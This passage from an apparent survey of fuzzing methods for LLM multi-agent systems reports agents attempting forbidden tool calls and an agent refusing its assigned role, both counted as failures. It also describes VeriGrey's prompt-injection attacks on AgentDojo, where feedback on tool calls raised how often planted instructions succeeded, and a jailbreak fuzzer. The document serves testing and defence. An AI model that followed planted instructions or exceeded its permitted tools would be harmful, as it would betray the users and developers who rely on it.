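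One investment application accounts for 11 of the 20 missed allowed-tool obligations. Many of these were handovers that the extraction had listed as tools but the test system couldn't call. A mechanically derived list can therefore include obligations that no test can meet, which lowers the score.

For restricted tools, the definition accepts a blocked call or a refusal as evidence, but the experiment counted only attempts to make a forbidden call. For the other 225 restrictions, we can't tell whether the request tested the restriction and the agent obeyed it, or the request never tested it. The 23 violations are also best read as a minimum, because an attempt counted only if it came from the agent that the request targeted. In a customer-service application with a reported score of 0 out of 4, a request aimed at the seat-booking agent led the triage agent to attempt a forbidden call instead.

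### Estimating what remains

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a change has made an agent worse, and defines coverage in five dimensions. In the table below, the first two ShortsMaker results come from the five invented runs, and the other three use additional invented numbers.

| Dimension | Formula | ShortsMaker |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | tools called ÷ tools available | 3/3 = 100% |
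| Decision path | distinct paths seen ÷ estimated number of paths | 4/8.5 = 47% |
| State | 1 − e^(−*n*/*λ*) | 39% if *n* = 10 and *λ* = 20 |
| Boundary | tool parameters tried at an extreme value ÷ all parameters with extremes | 1/2 = 50% |
| Model | models tested ÷ models that the agent should support | 1/2 = 50% |

A decision path is the series of actions and tool calls in a run, though the example counts only the tool calls. The total number of possible paths is usually unknown, so AgentAssay can estimate it with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

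estimated paths = *d* + *f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂)

Here *d* is the number of distinct paths seen, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. Many paths seen only once suggest that many others remain unseen. The five runs contain four distinct paths, three seen once and one seen twice. The estimated total is 4 + 9/2 = 8.5 paths, so the estimated coverage is 4/8.5, or about 47%.

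With so few runs, the percentage is very unstable. If a sixth run repeats run 3, the estimate falls to 4 + 4/4 = 5 and coverage jumps to 80%, although the agents took no new path. If the sixth run takes a fifth path, the estimate rises to 5 + 16/2 = 13 and coverage drops to 38%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that discovering a new path can temporarily lower this measure, and argues that the problem disappears as the number of observed paths grows.

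For state coverage, AgentAssay replaces the missing total with *λ*, the number of distinct states expected for an agent of this kind. Each state is a simplified record of a situation in a run, made up of the position in the workflow, the stored variables and a digest of the recent conversation. If the tests reach *n* distinct states, coverage is 1 − e^(−*n*/*λ*), so each additional state adds less and coverage approaches 100% without reaching it. The tester has to calibrate *λ* from earlier runs. Doubling it from 20 to 40 in the example would cut coverage from 39% to 22% with the same tests.

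Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the five dimensions, or the fifth root of their product. For ShortsMaker, it is about 54%. Bhardwaj prefers the geometric mean to an ordinary average because it penalises imbalance, and a zero in any dimension makes the overall score zero. The five separate figures are more useful to a developer, since covering an untested model takes different work from covering an untested parameter.

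### Percentages and open-ended novelty

Measuring coverage as a percentage of a fixed list of behaviours gives the tester a target and shows specific gaps, such as a tool that no test has called. However, leaving a behaviour off the list makes coverage look better than it is, and including one that can't occur makes 100% unreachable. More testing won't necessarily reveal either mistake.

Coverage can also stop guiding the fuzzer early when the list of behaviours is short. In ShortsMaker, the first run that matches the legal order raises inter-agent coverage from zero to 100%. In the single-test example, the test also covered every ordinary task, so only two anomalies were left that could raise either measure. If the final 85.7% refers to the same list, the rest of the campaign added no coverage.

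Novelty measures can register behaviour that nobody thought to list, such as the transition from *video* to *voice*, and they continue to distinguish between runs after the coverage percentages have levelled off. However, they don't show how much behaviour remains unobserved. Four distinct sequences could be most of what a system can do or a tiny fraction of it. When new sequences stop appearing, the fuzzer may have triggered them all or may be stuck.

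The formula from ecology is meant to provide both, but it fits fuzzing poorly. It treats the runs as random draws from an unchanging population, while a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its inputs in response to earlier runs. A system that can loop without limit also has no finite number of sequences to estimate. It would be more practical to steer the search by novelty and report coverage against a list that a developer has checked.

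### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The most direct evidence comes from VeriGrey, which Zhang and colleagues ran with its tool-call feedback switched off. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers can plant instructions. With GPT-4.1 as the model, the average share of an attacker's goals achieved at least once per campaign fell from 70.7% to 59.6%. For the hardest goals, it fell from 43.3% to 21.6%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the feedback favours test cases that lead to long, complex series of tool calls, which hard goals usually require.

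This is good evidence that feedback from tool calls helps an attack. It doesn't show how much each of the three novelty tests contributes, because the experiment removed the filter on seeds and the extra mutations together. The experiment also used one model and counted only successful attacks, so the feedback may not help find functional failures.

There is no comparable experiment for FLARE. Hui and colleagues compare it with other fuzzers, but those fuzzers could detect only crashes. LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates user inputs, achieved almost the same intra-agent coverage as FLARE (90.1% against 91.4%) but reported no functional failures because it could not recognise them. The difference in reported failures therefore does not show whether coverage guidance helps find failures.

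In Hui and colleagues' table, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro inside FLARE lowered intra-agent coverage from 91.4% to 81.6% and inter-agent coverage from 96.9% to 90.6%, but raised the number of functional failures from 56 to 67. The accompanying text gives different coverage figures. The new model also wrote the lists, matched the logs and judged the runs, so the result doesn't prove that coverage is useless. But it does mean that higher coverage in one configuration is no reason to expect it to find more faults. A fair test would keep the lists, the judge and the number of runs the same, and switch off only the feedback.

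Bhardwaj states as a formal proposition that higher coverage goes with a higher probability of detecting faults, and refers to the experiments for confirmation. But those experiments report the token counts, cost and response times of five models, and don't compare coverage with the number of faults found. Tests with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the tools in one application return errors or malformed data, but only to check that the agents carried on without crashing. They leave to future work the more relevant experiment of planting faults in the declared structure and counting how many the tests catch. Their 23 forbidden attempts are real findings, but the restricted-tool criterion is designed to find such attempts, so they don't show that covering agents or handovers exposes other faults.

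The evidence is more encouraging for ordinary code coverage of the harness. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which generates tests for model-dependent code that existing tests miss. Its gains in line and branch coverage were 76% and 85% larger than those of the strongest competing generator. Its tests also detected 43 of 250 past harness bugs, while the best competitor detected 2. It found 122 bugs in current versions of the ten agents, and developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the paper was submitted.

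HarnessTester also gives the model guidance on how the parts of a harness fit together, so more realistic tests may explain some of its advantage. A test can also execute faulty code without detecting the fault. In the study of the developers' own tests, 38% of the injected faults were in code that no test executed, and another 26% were in code that tests executed without detecting the fault. The tests caught only about 56% of the faults they reached.

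## Generating reliability tests and judging the runs

FLARE uses coverage to help choose which tests run next, but not to decide whether a run has failed. Two language-model agents decide that by comparing a shortened log of the run with the specification.

### Seeds and mutations

A seed in FLARE consists of a task input (the request that the application receives), a model configuration and an initial order of the agents. The configuration specifies each agent's language model and its temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

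FLARE fills the seed pool by giving a language model the application's documentation and asking it for task descriptions. A pool of *N* seeds contains *N* − 1 of these descriptions, plus one empty input that leaves the application's initial state unchanged. All seeds start with the application's configuration and default agent order, so at first they differ only in the task.

Each seed has a weight, and all weights start out equal. FLARE picks seeds at random in proportion to their weights:

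chance of choosing a seed = its weight ÷ the sum of all weights

FLARE then makes one variant of the chosen seed using two independent mutations. For the configuration mutation, it picks one agent at random and applies one of four operators, also chosen by weight: change the agent's temperature, switch it to a model from another family, do both, or leave it alone.

FLARE applies the order mutation only to free-form systems, replacing the initial order with one chosen at random from all possible orders. It doesn't change the order in workflow-based systems because doing so would break the developer's intended logic.

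The initial order might matter even when a model picks each speaker, because the selector prompt in Microsoft's AutoGen lists the available roles, and a model's choice can depend on the order of a list. But random orders ignore the dependencies between agents. Of the 24 orders of ShortsMaker's four agents, 18 don't start with the script writer. If a free-form version let the first agent on the list speak first, the director might start without a script, and FLARE could report a failure that its own mutation had caused.

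### Three rounds of feedback

After each run, FLARE checks whether cumulative coverage of either behaviours or speaking orders has grown. If it has, FLARE raises the weights of the parent seed and the mutation by a fixed step. Otherwise, it lowers them. Each weight has an upper and a lower limit.

Suppose a fixed-order ShortsMaker has 14 listed behaviours and three seeds: a video about volcanoes, a video about tying a bow tie, and the empty input. All weights start at 1.0, the step is 0.2 and the lower limit is 0.4. These numbers and the results below are invented.

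| Round | Seed (chance) | Operator (chance) | New coverage | Seed weight | Operator weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Volcanoes (33%) | Temperature (25%) | 12 behaviours, including the loop | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| 2 | Volcanoes (38%) | Model family (24%) | None | 1.2 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.8 |
| 3 | Bow tie (33%) | Temperature (30%) | An agent drifts from its objective | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.4 |

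The temperature operator now has the highest weight, but the results may not justify it. Almost any run would have added coverage in round 1, because no test had covered anything yet. In round 3, the drift could have come from the temperature, the new task or chance.

The only behaviour left is empty utterances, and each run that fails to produce them lowers a seed's weight. After at least ten such runs, all three seeds would be at the lower limit, and FLARE would again choose among them with equal probability.

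Hui and colleagues don't make clear whether FLARE stores successful variants. They mention updating the pool in their overview, but their detailed rule only changes weights. If FLARE discards its variants, each test changes the settings of at most one agent, and the search can't build on earlier changes the way it did from "good" to "bad!". If it keeps them, changes accumulate, and a later test might run every agent on a different model from the one the developer chose.

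### Why the task input stays fixed

In their introduction, Hui and colleagues describe FLARE as mutating user input, but their method section says the input never changes during mutation. The method section is more likely to be right because it gives a reason for keeping the input fixed. A different request would have a different correct answer, so the specification might no longer apply.

This reason is fairly weak, because the same specification can apply to different requests. For example, ShortsMaker's specification might require the script writer to turn the user's description into a script, whether the description is about volcanoes or glaciers. FLARE itself judges all the requests in its initial pool against one specification. Fixing the input does prevent mutations from producing requests outside the application's purpose, but it also limits the campaign to the requests generated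 at the start.

*Testing and Enhancing Multi-Agent Systems for Robust Code Generation* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fuzzer can reword a request and mostly keep its meaning. The systems tested have a planning agent that designs a solution and a coding agent that writes the program. The fuzzer starts with programming problems the system has already solved, and GPT-4o rewrites a problem by rephrasing a sentence, adding one, splitting one in two or merging two. The original test cases can still check the answer, so the fuzzer doesn't need a new specification.

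In one example, a system called PairCoder wrote correct code when asked to "return n-th Fibonacci number" but got an edge case wrong when asked to "give back the n-th number in the Fibonacci sequence". FLARE would find such a fault only if its initial requests included the wording that triggers it.

Lyu and colleagues' fuzzer runs each rewritten problem 10 times and counts a failure only if all 10 attempts fail. Otherwise, it scores the rewrite to decide whether to keep it as a seed:

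score = fall in the pass rate + average change in the plans

Suppose the system solves the original problem in 9 of 10 attempts and the rewritten one in 5 of 10, so its success rate falls by 0.4. If the plans have an average similarity of 0.8, the change in the plans adds 0.2, for a score of 0.6. The fuzzer keeps any rewrite with a score above zero, so it can build on wording that makes a problem harder without making it unsolvable. FLARE's coverage does not measure how close a run came to failing.

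The systems failed on 7.9% to 83.3% of the problems they had originally solved, depending on the system, model and dataset. Two developers examined 150 of the failures and classified 14 (9.3%) as invalid because the requirements were ambiguous and the rewrite had changed their meaning, which Hui and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

Requiring 10 failed attempts doesn't eliminate chance either, because the fuzzer can select a problem up to 15 times. If a system solves a problem in 20% of attempts regardless of wording, the chance that it fails all 10 attempts at a given version is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Over 15 versions, the chance that it fails all 10 attempts on at least one is about 82%. Some reported failures may therefore involve problems that the system could solve only occasionally even in their original wording.

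### From the log to a verdict

FLARE uses the full log of a run to measure coverage, but a condensed version to look for failures. The condensed log contains:

- the order in which the agents spoke
- a record of each tool call, with the caller, the tool and its output
- excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of each agent's messages
- a yes-or-no flag for a timeout or a cyclic dialogue

A failure agent compares this log with the four parts of the specification. It looks for four types of failure:

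| Type | Conditions for reporting it |
|---|---|
| Task execution | An agent's output doesn't match what the specification requires, or the agent exceeds its responsibilities or explicitly refuses them |
| Tool invocation | An agent calls a tool that the specification doesn't give it, or the call doesn't fit the tool's described parameters |
| Agent relationships | The agents depart from a fixed speaking order or, in a free-form system, violate a dependency |
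| System termination | The agents continue after the condition for ending has been met, or the run stops before it has been met |

For each breach, the failure agent names the part of the specification breached, describes the relevant segment of the log and gives a reason. If it finds no breach, it returns an empty result. A judge agent with the same log and specification then checks the report for mistakes and omissions and marks it correct or incorrect. The two agents repeat this process until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. Hui and colleagues don't say what happens to a breach still in dispute after the last round.

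An invented log of the volcano request shows how this could work:

| Part of the log | Content |
|---|---|
| Speaking order | Script writer, voice actor, graphic designer, director, then the same four again |
| Tool calls | *voice*, *image* and *video*, each returning a file, then the same three again |
| Excerpts | The director's first message ends by announcing that the video is ready |
| Loop flag | Yes |

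According to the specification, the run should end once the director has generated the video. The failure agent sees that *video* returned a file on the fourth turn and that the script writer spoke on the fifth. It reports a termination failure and describes both turns. The judge agent confirms that the agents continued after the condition for ending had been met, so it marks the report correct.

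The failure agent might also report a task execution failure because the script writer wrote a second script. This report is harder to judge because none of the three conditions clearly applies: the second script may be good, and writing scripts is the script writer's responsibility. But Hui and colleagues list repeating completed tasks as a cause of task execution failures, so the judge agent could reasonably accept the report. One faulty setting can therefore lead to one or two reported failures.

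### Failures outside the shipped configuration

If FLARE finds a failure after switching the director to another model, the application can fail with that model but may still work as shipped. This objection is an inference from the design of the mutations, and Hui and colleagues don't discuss it.

Results from Lyu and colleagues suggest that the choice of model can make a large difference. In one set of competition problems, the MetaGPT system failed on 39% of those it had originally solved with GPT-4o as its model, and on 83% with DeepSeek-Coder-V2. These experiments changed the model for all agents at once, so changing one agent's model might have a smaller effect.

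Failures with other models can still matter, since a developer may later switch to a cheaper model or have to replace one that the provider has withdrawn. To check the current version, a developer can rerun the request with the original settings, but one rerun without a failure proves little. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, a developer needs 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Hui and colleagues don't describe any such reruns.

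### Evidence lost in the condensed log

Hui and colleagues condense the log to remove noise, but this can also remove the evidence of a failure. Suppose the director writes a seven-sentence message whose third sentence says that the voice recording wouldn't open, so it left the video silent. An excerpt with only the first, fourth and seventh sentences would omit this. If *video* returned a file as usual, neither agent would have much reason to suspect a problem.

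Tool calls raise a similar concern. Hui and colleagues say each record contains the caller, the tool and the output, but they do not mention the arguments. They describe the records as detailed, so the arguments may be included. If they are not, the agents could recognise a call with the wrong parameters only from its output.

It is unknown how often FLARE misses failures for these reasons, but *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what happens when a judge sees almost none of the log. The experiment inserted one fault at a time into correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. One judge read only the customer's request and the final reply. Another, based on the same model, read every step and had instructions to check each one.

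Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. The reply-only judge flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, which looks like partial success. But Mohammadi also calculated how much more often it flagged a faulty run than the correct run from which it came:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

The result was zero for these faults because the judge received identical text in both cases. The judge that checked every step flagged all 200 faults of these types and none of the 100 correct runs.

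FLARE's condensed log is much closer to the full record than to the final reply alone. It keeps the speaking order and the tool calls, so the judge could still see that an eligibility check was missing. It is more likely to omit faults in what the agents write, but showing the judge more text may not be enough to catch them. In Mohammadi's experiment, the judge that read every step caught only 18% of the cases where the reply contained an invented promise.

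FLARE could use its coverage data as a partial safeguard against missed failures. The model that measures coverage reads the full log and can record that an agent drifted from its objective. If it records drift in a run where the failure agent found nothing, a person could inspect that run.

### Two agents with the same specification

The judge agent helps most with mistakes that the failure agent makes alone. If the specification doesn't require sound, both agents will probably accept a silent video, and adding more judges with the same specification won't help. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect specifications are the main threat to their results, but the judge agent's limited value in such cases is inferred here from the design.

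*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an ordering agent for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. The agent's built-in automated judge scores intent, brand voice and personalisation. In a batch of 100 rounds, the judge flagged no failures, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. The judge's narrow criteria may explain part of the gap. The study covers only one company's system.

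The two agents may also make the same mistakes when the specification is correct, since they run on the same underlying model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same errors when they judge which of two responses is better. They convert the average correlation between the judges' errors, *ρ*, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

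equivalent number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten judges based on open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones (2/1.56).

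That figure is only a rough guide to FLARE because Hossain and colleagues' judges voted separately. FLARE's agents discuss their findings, and that discussion could either correct a mistake or spread it.

Running the judge agent on another company's model would be an easy change, but the evidence on whether it would help is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer share more of their errors. In Hossain and colleagues' data, however, errors were about as correlated among strong models from different companies as among three Gemini models. The correlation between strong and open-weight models was far lower (0.07), but the open-weight judges in that comparison were right only about two-thirds of the time.

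### Testing the judges

FLARE's judges are software and can have faults too. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, argues that faults in an oracle are especially hard to notice because the oracle is what should have detected them.

Chen found such a fault when using τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. To score a run, the benchmark resets the database and carries out the reference solution, without restoring the agent's changes afterwards. Chen's software then read the database again, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Correcting this lowered the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent ranked first. The benchmark's own runner doesn't read the database a second time, so it isn't affected.

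Chen recommends testing an oracle on cases with known answers. For example, the oracle should fail a run in which the agent did nothing and pass the reference solution. A tester could check FLARE the same way with pairs of logs, such as a correct ShortsMaker run that stops after the video and a copy in which the agents start again. FLARE's two judging agents should report a failure only in the second log.

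The correct logs are essential to this test because they expose false alarms. In Mohammadi's experiment, a judge based on a smaller model flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 correct ones. Hui and colleagues had people check the specifications but did not report a false-alarm rate for the two agents.

The test should also use applications that don't appear in the agents' prompts. The failure agent's prompt contains a worked example of a relationship failure from Business Challenge Resolver, apparently one of the evaluated applications, and FLARE reports a relationship failure in that application. The behaviour-space prompt has a similar overlap with ShortsMaker.

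## What reliability fuzzing has found

Hui and colleagues ran FLARE on 16 AutoGen applications and report 61 failures, of which 56 were functional failures and 5 were crashes. This is the most direct evidence that a fuzzer can find functional failures in complete multi-agent applications, but they report no independent confirmation. Three other projects tested narrower targets (teams of coding agents, tool descriptions, and the underlying frameworks) and did more to check their findings.

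### The applications and the competing fuzzers

The 16 applications include a chess simulation, a recruitment helper, a grant writer and ShortsMaker. They are small, and popularity was a weak filter, since one had no stars on GitHub. They come from only nine repositories, with five from one repository of AutoGen design patterns and four from another, so they are less varied than 16 separate projects would be.

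The comparison uses three existing fuzzers:

- **LLM-Fuzzer** uses a language model to vary text. Its developers built it for jailbreak testing, and Hui and colleagues adapted it to vary the user's request.
- **PythonFuzz** brings the logic of AFL to Python. It flips bits and shuffles bytes.
- **Frelatage** fuzzes Python programs that take structured data, using dictionaries and type hints to produce plausible inputs.

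### Coverage

FLARE had the highest average on all four coverage measures:

| Measure | FLARE | Best competitor | FLARE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 94.2% | LLM-Fuzzer | 7.2 points |
| Branch coverage | 81.7% | LLM-Fuzzer | 4.9 points |
| Inter-agent coverage | 96.9% | Frelatage | 9.5 points |
| Intra-agent coverage | 91.4% | LLM-Fuzzer | 1.3 points |

The abstract gives 91.1% for intra-agent coverage, but the 16 individual scores average 91.4%.

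FLARE's lead in intra-agent coverage is too small to mean much. It scored higher than LLM-Fuzzer on eight applications, lower on five and the same on three. Without the three anomalies that FLARE adds to every list, both tools reached 100% on every application. Hui and colleagues acknowledge no significant difference and explain that most agents in these applications have one simple task, which an ordinary run already covers. If so, intra-agent coverage gave FLARE little guidance.

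The lead in inter-agent coverage depends on very few applications, although it looks more substantial. LLM-Fuzzer averaged 84.4%, which is 12.5 points lower. The two tools scored the same on 14 applications, and the whole gap comes from the chess simulation and an image explainer, where LLM-Fuzzer covered no legal speaking order. On an application with one legal order, a single matching run could have closed the gap. Hui and colleagues don't report repeated campaigns or the number of tests each tool ran, so LLM-Fuzzer may have scored lower by chance or because it ran fewer tests. Frelatage's average isn't strictly comparable because it leaves out an application on which Frelatage could not run.

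### The 61 failures

Hui and colleagues sort the failures by type and cause:

| Type | Causes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution | Departure from instructions (15), missing response (4), malformed output (2), repetition of finished work (2), wrong role (1), refusal (1) | 25 |
| Tool invocation | Tool error without recovery (7), required tool not called (5), call that doesn't fit the tool's specification (4) | 16 |
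| Termination | Turn limit too low (6), faulty stopping condition (5) | 11 |
| Agent relationships | Wrong speaking order (4) | 4 |
| Crash | Not classified | 5 |

The paper's text does not always match these counts. The introduction describes 61 multi-agent failures plus 5 crashes, but the 61 already include the crashes. The discussion of termination failures lists 6 faulty stopping conditions and 4 low turn limits, which add up to 10 instead of 11.

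FLARE reported functional failures in 14 of the 16 applications. In one of them, Financial Reporter, an agent had instructions to analyse property listings in Rome but processed data for Milan. It is unclear how much the developer can do about this error, because the model may make it only occasionally, and FLARE may have switched the agent to a different model before the run. Hui and colleagues don't give the settings under which it occurred.

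Another failure occurred during a survey of papers on arXiv. The Engineer agent wrote a script to collect the papers, but it required a software package that doesn't exist. When the script failed, the UserProxy agent crashed. The application had no fallback, so the whole task failed. The developer can fix this regardless of which model wrote the script, for example by catching the error and returning it to Engineer. Hui and colleagues count this as a tool invocation failure even though an agent crashed, so the boundary between functional failures and crashes isn't sharp.

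The 7 tool errors without recovery and the 11 termination failures are probably the most useful findings for developers, because most should point to a missing error handler, a faulty condition or a limit that is too low. The 15 departures from instructions are harder to act on unless developers know how often they recur under the original settings.

### Crashes as a fair comparison

Only FLARE could recognise the 56 functional failures, so they can't be used to judge which tool searches best. But all four tools could report crashes. LLM-Fuzzer found 6, FLARE 5, Frelatage 4 and PythonFuzz 2.

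FLARE missed at least five crashes that other tools found. LLM-Fuzzer found crashes in three applications where FLARE found none (Company Researcher, Game Creator and ShortsMaker), and Frelatage found crashes in two more (Customer Onboarding and Image Explainer). Hui and colleagues say that LLM-Fuzzer found one crash more than FLARE, which occurred when a prompt injection overflowed the model's context window, but one is only the difference between the two tools' totals. FLARE may have missed these crashes because it doesn't change the user's request during mutation, while the other tools concentrate on varying the input.

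### Did anyone confirm the failures?

Hui and colleagues call the 56 functional failures previously unknown, but they don't report any replies from the applications' developers. Someone may have looked at the failures to assign the causes in the table, but the paper doesn't explain how this was done or whether any of the reported failures were false positives.

The lack of confirmation matters more because switching FLARE to Gemini 3 Pro raised the number of functional failures to 67, while the number of crashes stayed the same. Hui and colleagues attribute the increase to the model's better reasoning, which they think lets it detect subtler discrepancies. This is plausible, but the increase could also come from the judge raising more false alarms.

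They also say that coverage remained stable or improved slightly, but both agent coverage measures fell in their table. The figures they cite for intra-agent coverage (94.71%) and inter-agent coverage (83.75%) appear to be mislabeled statement and branch coverage. The 6.3-point fall in inter-agent coverage could be due to chance, since one of the 16 applications dropping from 100% to zero would produce the same fall.

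### Coding agents and known answers

A fuzzer doesn't need to extract a specification if it can start from tasks with known answers. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, a retitled version of their study of reworded programming problems, use the test cases that come with each problem. They tested three multi-agent systems:

- **Self-Collaboration** has separate agents for planning, coding and testing.
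- **MetaGPT** imitates a software company with five agents.
- **PairCoder** generates several plans and selects one before writing code.

Each system ran with three different models on four sets of problems.

The fuzzer chooses seeds by Monte Carlo tree search. The original problem is the root of a tree, and each rewording branches from the version it altered. This kind of search generally favours branches that have scored well, here by lowering the success rate or changing the agents' plans, but still tries some it has rarely visited. Once the system fails all 10 attempts at a version, the fuzzer stops working on that branch. Lyu and colleagues don't compare the tree search with random selection, so it's unclear how much it contributes, as with FLARE's coverage guidance.

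The highest loss, MetaGPT's 83.3% on competition problems, is based on small numbers: the system originally solved only about 25 problems and lost 21 of them. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the losses with GPT-3.5 were:

| System | Solved problems lost |
|---|---|
| PairCoder | 11.8% |
| Self-Collaboration | 32.6% |
| MetaGPT | 42.2% |

Lyu and colleagues attribute PairCoder's advantage to choosing among several plans. But PairCoder lost 76% on CoderEval, which is based on real software projects. PairCoder normally refines its code using public test cases, which CoderEval doesn't provide.

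These results depend on the rewordings keeping the meaning of the problem. In a manual check of 500 random rewordings, 99.2% did, but in the sample of 150 failures, 9.3% were invalid because of ambiguity. The fuzzer searches for versions that cause failures, and an ambiguous or altered problem is more likely to cause one, so a low error rate among all generated tests doesn't guarantee a low rate among the reported failures. This is true of any fuzzer that selects tests by their results.

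### Where the coding agents went wrong

Two developers judged that in 113 of the 150 failures (75.3%), the plan was logically correct but the coding agent failed to implement it. Lyu and colleagues call this the planner-coder gap. In another 23 cases (15.3%), the plan was wrong.

One problem was to write a program that removes all duplicates from a list, meaning every number that appears more than once, so 1, 2, 2, 3 should become 1, 3. The planner repeated the phrase "remove all duplicates" without explaining it, and the coding agent kept one copy of each number, which would give 1, 2, 3. Misunderstandings of a central concept like this made up about a third of the planner-coder failures. Others involved conditions, edge cases, complicated logic and phrases about quantities or positions.

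Whether the coding agent is at fault is debatable, since the plan left an ambiguous phrase unexplained. The study also doesn't show that dividing the work among agents caused the failures, because Lyu and colleagues don't report how a single model handled the same rewordings. But the finding shows a limit of inter-agent coverage. The planner and the coding agent spoke in the right order, so a measure based only on speaking order would count the handover as covered even though some meaning was lost.

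Lyu and colleagues tried to close the gap with a monitor agent, which explains the plan to the coding agent and then checks the code against the plan once. They also gave the systems several wordings of each problem. The repaired systems solved 40.0% to 88.9% of the problems that the originals had failed.

These percentages probably overstate the benefit. Lyu and colleagues treat the original systems' success rate on these problems as zero because the systems had failed 10 times in a row. But a system that solves a problem in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in 10 new attempts, even without repair. Lyu and colleagues should have also given the original systems 10 new attempts.

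A second experiment avoids this flaw and gives better evidence that the repair works. It reran the whole fuzzing process on the repaired systems, and the fuzzer found fewer failures in all three. On HumanEval, the reduction ranged from 31.2% to 85.7%, depending on the system and model.

### Was FLARE the first?

Hui and colleagues claim that, to their knowledge, FLARE is the first automated testing solution for LLM-based multi-agent systems. That claim is too broad, because Lyu and colleagues' study appeared in October 2025, about six months before FLARE, and their fuzzer automatically generates tests, runs them on multi-agent systems and checks whether the resulting programs work.

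Hui and colleagues also claim, more narrowly, that FLARE is the first functional testing framework tailored for such systems. This is easier to defend if it means a framework for applications with different purposes. Lyu and colleagues' fuzzer works only on programming problems with ready-made test cases, while FLARE can derive a specification for a video maker or a recruitment helper. FLARE also measures coverage of the agents' behaviours and speaking orders. Hui and colleagues don't discuss the earlier study in their related work section. Their bibliography shows that they were still working on the paper in January 2026, so the two projects may have overlapped.

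### Misleading tool descriptions

FLARE reported four tool calls that didn't fit the tool's specification. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) looks instead for calls that fit the tool's description but still fail. An agent relies on this description to decide when and how to use the tool, so a missing detail can mislead the agent even if the tool's code works as intended.

Their main example is a map search tool that rejects queries of 100 characters or more, a limit its description doesn't mention. ToolFuzz finds such errors in four steps:

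1. It runs the tool on its own with many generated arguments. It tracks how the code handles them, so that it can produce arguments in the right format, and keeps those that cause an error.
2. It asks a language model to call the tool with each of these arguments. If the model refuses because the argument conflicts with the description, ToolFuzz discards it.
3. A language model writes a realistic user request that contains the argument.
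4. The agent receives the request, and ToolFuzz records whether the tool raises an error.

To find wrong answers, ToolFuzz uses a form of the metamorphic testing that Huo and colleagues recommend. It submits the same query in several wordings, such as "grocery store near San Jose" and "supermarket near SJ USA". In this example, three wordings returned no results and one returned 10.

ToolFuzz reports a wrong answer only if the tool calls differ between wordings of the same prompt, the tool's outputs differ too, and the agent's answer doesn't match what a language model expects. Milev and colleagues say the last check also helps when the agent is consistently wrong. But because all three checks must fail, the last one can only remove reports. If every wording leads to the same wrong call and output, ToolFuzz misses the error.

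ToolFuzz uses more internal information than a strictly black-box tester has, because it tracks arguments inside the tool and compares tool calls. It tests a single agent with its tools, so it can't find faults in how several agents work together.

Milev and colleagues tested 32 tools from LangChain, a popular agent framework, and 35 that they wrote themselves. They compared ToolFuzz with two simpler methods, in which a language model writes test requests after reading either the tool's description or both the description and the code:

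| | Description only | Description and code | ToolFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests tested for tool errors | 28,824 | 20,440 | 3,297 |
| Distinct tool errors | 38 | 42 | 41 |
| Requests tested for wrong answers | 7,308 | 9,701 | 2,521 |
| Requests flagged | 124 | 178 | 1,156 |
| Flagged requests confirmed by hand | 11 | 15 | 622 |

According to the abstract, ToolFuzz finds 20 times as many erroneous inputs as the simpler methods. This advantage applies only to wrong answers, where the table shows an even larger difference. For tool errors, ToolFuzz found about as many distinct faults as the simpler methods but needed far fewer requests.

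The manual check showed that 46% of ToolFuzz's reports of wrong answers were false alarms. The 622 confirmed reports are counted by request, not by fault, so several could have the same cause, such as one missing sentence in a tool's description.

One confirmed fault was in a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. When a user asked for cancer papers from 2020, the agent added "2020" to the search terms and received a paper from 2024. PubMed has a special syntax for dates that the tool's description didn't mention. After Milev and colleagues added it to the description, the agent wrote a correct query and received a paper from 2020.

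They also had a language model rewrite tool descriptions using the failing requests. On tasks using LangChain's GitHub tools, this raised the agent's success rate from 62.6% to 68.8%, compared with 64.5% when the model rewrote the descriptions without the failing requests. For a set of file-management tools, the rate rose from 22.2% to 33.4%, but rewriting from only the original description and source code raised it to 31.9%, so most of that improvement did not depend on the failing requests.

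### Bugs in the frameworks

A multi-agent application can also fail because of a fault in its framework. In *LOGICHUNTER*, Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) fuzz the frameworks LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. They test the functions developers call, not complete applications, so they can check the results against the frameworks' documentation and code.

LogicHunter extracts the rules for valid arguments from the code and collects examples of real use from other projects. A language model combines them into small working programs, then alters the programs to test unusual but valid cases. It also adds assertions, which are checks that fail if the result looks wrong. A failed assertion still has to be investigated, because the model's interpretation of what the function should do may be wrong.

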